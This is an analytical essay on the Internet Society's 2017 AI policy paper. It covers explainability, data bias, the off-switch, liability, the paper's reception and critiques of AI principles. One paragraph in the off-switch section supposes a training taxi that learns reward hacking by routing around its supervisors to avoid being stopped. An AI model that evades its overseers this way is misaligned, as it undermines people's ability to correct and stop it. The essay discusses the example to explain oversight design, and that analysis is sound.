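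However, even a short explanation can help an attacker. In the earlier spam filter example, adding "meeting" to a message with "prize" cut its estimated chance of being spam from 87% to 40%. A spammer who was given this explanation would use both words in the next message, and it would reach the inbox. The conflict is therefore serious for spam filters and fraud detection, where the person asking may be the attacker, and mild for the taxi, but the policy paper gives the same advice for every service.

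Secrecy also weakens security, because outsiders often find flaws that a company has missed. The recommendation to protect good-faith researchers deals with part of this problem. Someone who found that a sticker on a road sign makes the taxi misread it could tell the manufacturer without fear of prosecution, and the manufacturer wouldn't have to publish its model.

### Data that are never complete

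No dataset is free of all bias, error and omission, so no developer can fully meet the paper's standard for training data. But the recommendation begins by asking for "careful thought", and a sympathetic reader could read all of it as a duty to take care. The EU AI Act follows that approach, requiring data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

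Even data that meet the standard can lead to unfair decisions. Goodman and Flaxman simulated a lender with records of 500 people, in which white and non-white borrowers were equally likely to repay (95%). The lender is cautious, and makes a loan only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval for repayment is above 90%. Their method, logistic regression, measures uncertainty in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a group with n people in the records, the lender's condition is then approximately:

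ln(0.95/0.05) − 1.96/√(0.95 × 0.05 × n) > ln(0.90/0.10)

If 50 of the 500 people are non-white, the lower end is about 84% for them and 93% for the other 450. The lender accepts every white applicant and refuses every non-white one. A group meets the condition only if it has at least 145 people, or 29% of the records. This agrees with the simulation, where the refusals stopped at about 30%.

The records in this example are accurate and representative of the population. The minority is disadvantaged because it is small and the lender dislikes uncertainty. One remedy is to deliberately make the data less representative by collecting extra records from the smaller group, as public health researchers sometimes do.

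Removing race from the records doesn't solve bias either, because addresses can stand in for race, as they do in the criminal risk scores. Goodman and Flaxman concluded that banning the direct use of sensitive data would be ineffective and that banning the use of everything correlated with it would be infeasible.

A developer checking for racial bias may need to know people's race, which is hard to reconcile with the policy paper's advice to collect as little data as possible. The Internet Society doesn't mention this conflict. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, addresses it by letting more companies process sensitive data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards.

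### The off-switch and human oversight

The Internet Society wants a human to be able to interrupt or shut down any autonomous system, but doesn't specify how this should work. A driverless taxi that loses power on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it, so its off switch should make it pull over. The paper also doesn't say whether the passenger, the operator or the police should control the switch.

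A system that learns can learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose a self-driving taxi in training earns a point for each completed trip, and supervisors often stop it on one street where it drives badly. It could earn more points by driving better there or by taking longer routes that avoid the supervisors. The second is a form of reward hacking. The designer can weaken the incentive to avoid supervisors by leaving interrupted trips out of the score, but an inspector who only tests the stop button won't discover whether the designer has done this.

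Downloadable software raises a further difficulty, because a company can shut down a model on its own servers but not the copies on other people's computers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act similarly requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to intervene or to stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. The European Parliament and Council explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance harder than expected. However, the Act leaves most requirements for cars, including the taxi, to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

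The same amendments weakened the Act's closest equivalent to "algorithmic literacy". Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to support that knowledge, partly because legislators thought the stricter duty was too burdensome for small companies.

### Who pays

It is easy to tell whether a government has met the demand to "assign liability up-front". The policy paper suggests no rule for dividing liability, which is understandable because the Internet Society has members all over the world and countries' laws differ. But the paper could have set out the main options, such as making the manufacturer pay regardless of fault or making the victim prove negligence.

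The EU chose the first option in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. Software counts as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The injured cyclist could claim against the carmaker, and against the supplier if its model was defective. If the technology's complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, she may only need to show that one is likely, and the court will then presume it. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption, but it can't avoid liability simply because nobody understands the model.

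The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so an older taxi would come under the previous directive. They cover death, injury, and damage to property or data. They don't cover purely financial losses, so the Austrian phone customer couldn't use them.

### Abilities, jobs and open governance

The Internet Society developed its principles "in reference to" the six abilities it promotes for Internet users, but it never shows which principle follows from which ability. The link to trust is fairly easy to guess, because the organization's *About ISOC* defines the ability to trust in terms of security, reliability and stability, which fits the recommendations on testing and secure devices.

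Under the ability to innovate, however, the organisation opposes "governmental or nongovernmental restrictions on the evolution and use of Internet technology", and a compulsory off-switch looks like such a restriction. The organisation could reply that the other abilities depend on trust, as *About ISOC* also states, so a rule that protects trust protects innovation too, but it doesn't make this argument in the policy paper. The abilities also predate the problem, since a 2007 speech reproduced in the Internet Society's *Dialogue Forum on Internet Rights* (2011) lists all six in a discussion of rights on the Internet.

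The economic principle is the weakest of the seven. It calls for opportunities for all, but its only recommendation is a dialogue, possibly about education, universal income and social services. This is partly understandable, because estimates of the share of US jobs at risk ranged from 9% to 47% and an Internet organisation has no special knowledge of welfare policy. But such wide uncertainty was a good reason to recommend better measurement, such as regular official surveys of which tasks employers had automated.

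The open governance principle also calls for a process, but here the Internet Society had more experience to draw on. Under this principle, those who govern AI should be inclusive and transparent, accept collective responsibility, make decisions that work in practice, and cooperate with other bodies. The Internet Society's *Internet Governance* (2016) restates these attributes as questions, such as whether people significantly affected by a decision can take part, and whether language or cost keeps them out. Its main example of success is the plan to move oversight of the Internet's central address records away from the US government. Companies, experts and civil society groups worked on the plan for more than two years, in over 600 meetings and calls and more than 32,000 mailing-list messages.

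Critics have doubts about the model even for the Internet. DeNardis and Raymond object that people often treat participation by many groups as valuable in itself, when it is one possible way to reach goals such as security and openness. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* warns that the label can hide corporate self-regulation.

The model may suit AI less well than it suits the Internet. Internet standards spread largely through voluntary adoption, and a network has a strong reason to adopt them because it otherwise can't exchange data with other networks. A taxi company that ignores a voluntary safety standard can still carry passengers, so somebody with legal powers has to enforce the standard.

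## How the paper was used and cited

The Internet Society was the first to use the policy paper. Within two months, it was recommending the paper in public debate, and in October 2017 it presented the paper's seven principles to an official inquiry in France.

### A post, a hearing and a bigger report

In June 2017, the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, held discussions in Paris on whether AI would replace human labour. Constance Bommelaer de Leusse, then the Internet Society's senior director for global Internet policy, used the occasion to recommend the policy paper as a way to "balance the headlines with insights and facts" in *The Future Internet I Want for Me, Myself and AI* (Bommelaer de Leusse, 2017). She also quoted its principle that people need to understand AI services in order to trust them. She had commented on the policy paper before it came out.

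Her post was more careful about jobs than the paper, which had given only the 47% estimate. She gave a range of 9% to 47%, explained that the OECD and the University of Oxford had measured the risk differently, and added that the estimates alone gave an incomplete picture.

Cédric Villani, a member of parliament and Fields Medal-winning mathematician, led the French inquiry and was preparing a national strategy for AI. Bommelaer de Leusse gave evidence in October, and the Internet Society sent written comments, which appear in *How Governments Can Be Smart about Artificial Intelligence* (Bommelaer de Leusse, 2017). CircleID, a website about the Internet industry, republished both of her posts.

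The written comments repeat the seven principles almost word for word but only link to the seventeen recommendations. This was a poor choice for readers who were drafting policy. The accountability principle, for example, calls only for "legal certainty and accountability", and a reader has to follow the link to learn that the paper recommends that governments decide in advance who is liable.

The rest of the comments were new. Bommelaer de Leusse argued that the debate was too narrow, because people talked about robots and self-driving cars and overlooked the algorithms that already influenced what they read, what they bought and even how they voted. She also expected voice assistants to become a main entry point to the Internet. Someone who uses a search engine to find a plumber gets a page of links, but a voice assistant may suggest only one firm. Whoever runs the assistant then has great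 power over which plumbers get work, and may favour those that pay.

She warned that such platforms could become "monopolistic walled gardens" unless governments maintained competition and reasonable access to data. The policy paper had raised a similar worry in one sentence, that speech and smart agents might affect how open the Internet is, but none of its recommendations dealt with it. She also suggested that governments fund long-term research and release non-sensitive public data. She offered as a model the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which has both industry and civil society on its board.

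These suggestions suited a national government better than most of the original seventeen did, and the worry about assistants is more relevant now that hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots questions every week. The comments were less careful about economics, claiming without a source that AI could double economic growth rates by 2035.

Bommelaer de Leusse credited the points about everyday algorithms and assistants to another publication, the Internet Society's 2017 Global Internet Report, *Paths to Our Digital Future*. This much broader study covered six forces expected to change the Internet over the next five to ten years, one of which was AI. NGI's *Governance and Ethics in a World of AI* (2018), part of a consultation for the European Commission's Next Generation Internet programme, summarises the report's AI chapter.

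According to the summary, the report shared topics with the policy paper, including privacy, transparency and jobs, but paid more attention to governments as users of AI and warned that AI could become an unaccountable tool for making policy. It also reported forecasts that the leading technology firms would control the market for AI platforms for the foreseeable future. NGI does not mention the policy paper. Less than a year after publication, the larger report was probably the better-known statement of the Internet Society's views on AI.

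### Found on the fourth page of Google, or later

The best record of the paper's place among other AI guidelines is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019), by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of the Swiss university ETH Zurich. They wanted to know whether the many organisations publishing principles for AI agreed with each other.

They first found 27 documents through four web pages that collect links to such documents. Then they searched Google for six phrases, including "AI principles" and "ethical AI", in private browsing mode and logged out of their accounts. The first 30 results for each phrase led to 13 more documents. Results 31 to 200 for all six phrases, 1,020 links in total, led to another 15, including the policy paper. They found 17 more by following up references in the documents they already had, and the last 12 by watching for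 new publications until 23 April 2019, for a total of 84.

The policy paper was not easy to find. Jobin and her colleagues did not find it through any of the four link collections, and it did not appear in the first three pages of Google results. This may be partly because its title contains none of the six search phrases. The search does not show whether other guidelines cited the paper, because the researchers had already found it through Google before they began following up references.

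The paper was also early. Only 15 of the dated documents on the researchers' list came before it, or 16 counting IBM's principles, which the list dates to January 2018, a year too late. Most of the well-known company principles, including those of Google and Microsoft, came later. The paper may have influenced them, but similar principles are weak evidence of that, because many organisations were responding to the same news stories and research.

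### What the reviewers took from it

To compare the documents, one researcher tagged every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped these under 11 headings. Five of the headings appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency (73 of 84), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

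The policy paper is reference 36 in the preprint of the review, which a journal later published. The researchers cite it about two dozen times, under all five of the common headings and four others. Some of these citations fit the paper much better than others.

| Claim in the review | Other documents cited for it | Basis in the policy paper |
|---|---|---|
| Settle legal liability "upfront" | None | A recommendation |
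| Create socio-economic opportunities | None | A principle |
| Collect little data and control access to them | One | A recommendation |
| Report potential harm (whistleblowing) | Two | Loose: it covers security flaws and design flaws |
| Protect the freedom to flourish | None | None |
| Increase human dignity | One | None |
| Promote dignity through governance initiatives | None | None |

The first row lists the paper's most distinctive contribution to the review. Several other documents called for clear rules on liability, but the researchers credit only the Internet Society with the advice to settle liability before anything goes wrong.

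The last three rows look like mistakes. The words "dignity" and "flourish" do not appear in the policy paper, and no passage clearly expresses either idea. The researchers still kept all three citations when the review appeared in a journal in September 2019.

They may have confused two references. Ryan and Stahl's later review, *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, attributes the idea that AI should promote people's "rights, dignity and freedom to flourish" to two other organisations, the Finnish company Tieto and the non-profit The Future Society. The Future Society is the likelier source of the confusion because its document contains a set of "Principles for the Governance of AI", which would also explain the odd reference to governance initiatives.

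Jobin and colleagues also missed the policy paper's recommendation against training AI on data that are "biased, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading". They cite ten other documents, but not this paper, for the importance of accurate, complete or diverse data.

None of this has much effect on the review's main findings. If The Future Society was the real source, it would replace the policy paper in the count for dignity. The policy paper would still count under freedom and autonomy, because it calls for people to know more about AI. But anyone who relies on the review for the Internet Society's views will get a few things wrong.

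The same citations can be used to check roughly whether the October hearing influenced Villani. His report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, came out in March 2018 and is also among the 84 documents. The researchers cite it together with the policy paper for only one claim, that AI should benefit everyone, and two other documents make that claim too. So there is little sign that Villani adopted the seven principles. This is inconclusive, though, because the researchers used only the parts of his report on ethics and inclusion, and any influence from the Internet Society's advice about competition and access to data would have appeared in other parts.

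### Later reviews

In 2021, Mark Ryan and Bernd Carsten Stahl published a study that aimed to turn general principles into instructions for people who develop or use AI. They examined 91 sets of guidelines, most of them from the earlier review. They cite the policy paper twice, for its practical advice that security researchers should disclose the flaws they find and that people should be able to interrupt a system or shut it down.

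Ryan and Stahl reproduced both points only in part. The Internet Society had paired the duty to disclose flaws with protection from prosecution for researchers who act in good faith. Ryan and Stahl kept the duty but left out the protection, presumably because only governments can provide it and the review was not meant for policymakers. The Internet Society also wanted an off-switch in any autonomous system, whereas Ryan and Stahl wrote that a shutdown should be possible when there is potential harm.

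Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information technology and privacy, included the policy paper in a collection of 22 sets of AI principles. He combined these with eight sets of more general information technology principles to produce a list of 50 principles, then scored each of the 22 sets by how many of the 50 it reflected at least modestly. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, list the policy paper as an introduction for policymakers, which is how the Internet Society intended it.

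These reviews show that specialists knew about the paper, but not that they found it persuasive, because a review meant to cover every set of guidelines will include good and bad ones. There seems to be no record of a government citing the paper as a reason for a decision, or of a company changing a product because of it, either of which would be stronger evidence of influence.

### The case against principles

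Nobody seems to have published a critique of the policy paper itself, but critics have often criticized AI principles in general. Some of their objections fit this paper better than others.

One objection, which Ryan and Stahl attribute to Brent Mittelstadt, is that principles make people appear to agree when they don't. For example, the 73 documents counted as supporting transparency include both the policy paper and three documents that call for the disclosure of source code. The Internet Society advised against full transparency, so a company that kept its code secret could follow its advice and still go against that of the other three.

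A second complaint is that principles are too abstract to use. Brey, Lundgren and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this problem in *Guidelines for the development and use of SIS*, for an EU research project on "smart information systems" (AI and big data). They distinguished four levels of guidance, from general values down to specific actions, and tied the lower levels to the stages of a project, such as preparing the data or evaluating the model.

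The policy paper gives privacy advice at two levels of detail. "Privacy is key" is a general value, and the instruction to use only the data a system needs is more specific. At the most detailed level, the paper would have to tell a lender's engineers to list every item in their customer records before training begins, write down why the model needs it, and delete any item it doesn't need. The paper doesn't go that far, and perhaps a short paper for policymakers shouldn't. Brey and colleagues wrote far more detailed guidelines, and even they thought developers would need training before they could apply them.

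The lack of enforcement is a more serious weakness. Of the 84 documents in the 2019 review, 24 were addressed to the issuer's own staff or members. Employees can cite even vague company principles when their managers ask for something that breaks them. The Internet Society addressed its principles to policymakers and others, and nobody had promised to follow them.

Jobin and her colleagues also mention the suspicion that companies publish principles to avoid regulation. That suspicion doesn't fit this paper, because the Internet Society is a non-profit and, in several of its recommendations, asks governments to clarify or change the law.

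Some of the documents in the 2019 review raise the more relevant objection that people who trust AI may examine it less closely and expect less of the companies that make it. This criticism applies to the Internet Society more than to most organizations, because it took up AI largely because it wanted people to trust the Internet. It had a partial answer, since it also wanted the public to know enough to question AI systems' decisions. But informed people may well trust some systems less, and the paper does not mention that this could be a good result.

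Defenders of principles can reply that principles were never meant to work alone. They create shared expectations, which others can later turn into something stricter. Ryan and Stahl say that guidelines can become part of technical standards, company rules and legislation, which regulators can enforce. There is some evidence that guidelines build on each other. Brey and colleagues began with more than 70 sets of guidelines, selected 25 that suited their purpose, and based their own closely on those of an EU expert group.

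Many organisations had asked for the kinds of rules that the EU later passed, so those laws are better evidence for the influence of AI principles as a whole than for that of the Internet Society's paper. The paper's advice to settle liability in advance was more unusual, so a law that adopted it would be stronger evidence. But lawyers had been debating who should pay for defective products long before AI, so the idea could easily have come from them.

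### Still online in 2026

The Internet Society's news site also lists *A Policy Framework for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from the Canadian Internet Society. It comes from a national body, so it does not replace the global organisation's position.

The Internet Society still had the 2017 paper on its website in 2026, with no notice that it was out of date or that a newer text had replaced it. An official who read it there could conclude that all AI in use is narrow, and would not learn that the EU's highest court has since ruled on the right to an explanation. A short note at the top with the date of the last review would tell readers whether the principles, which the paper called "a first attempt", had been revisited.
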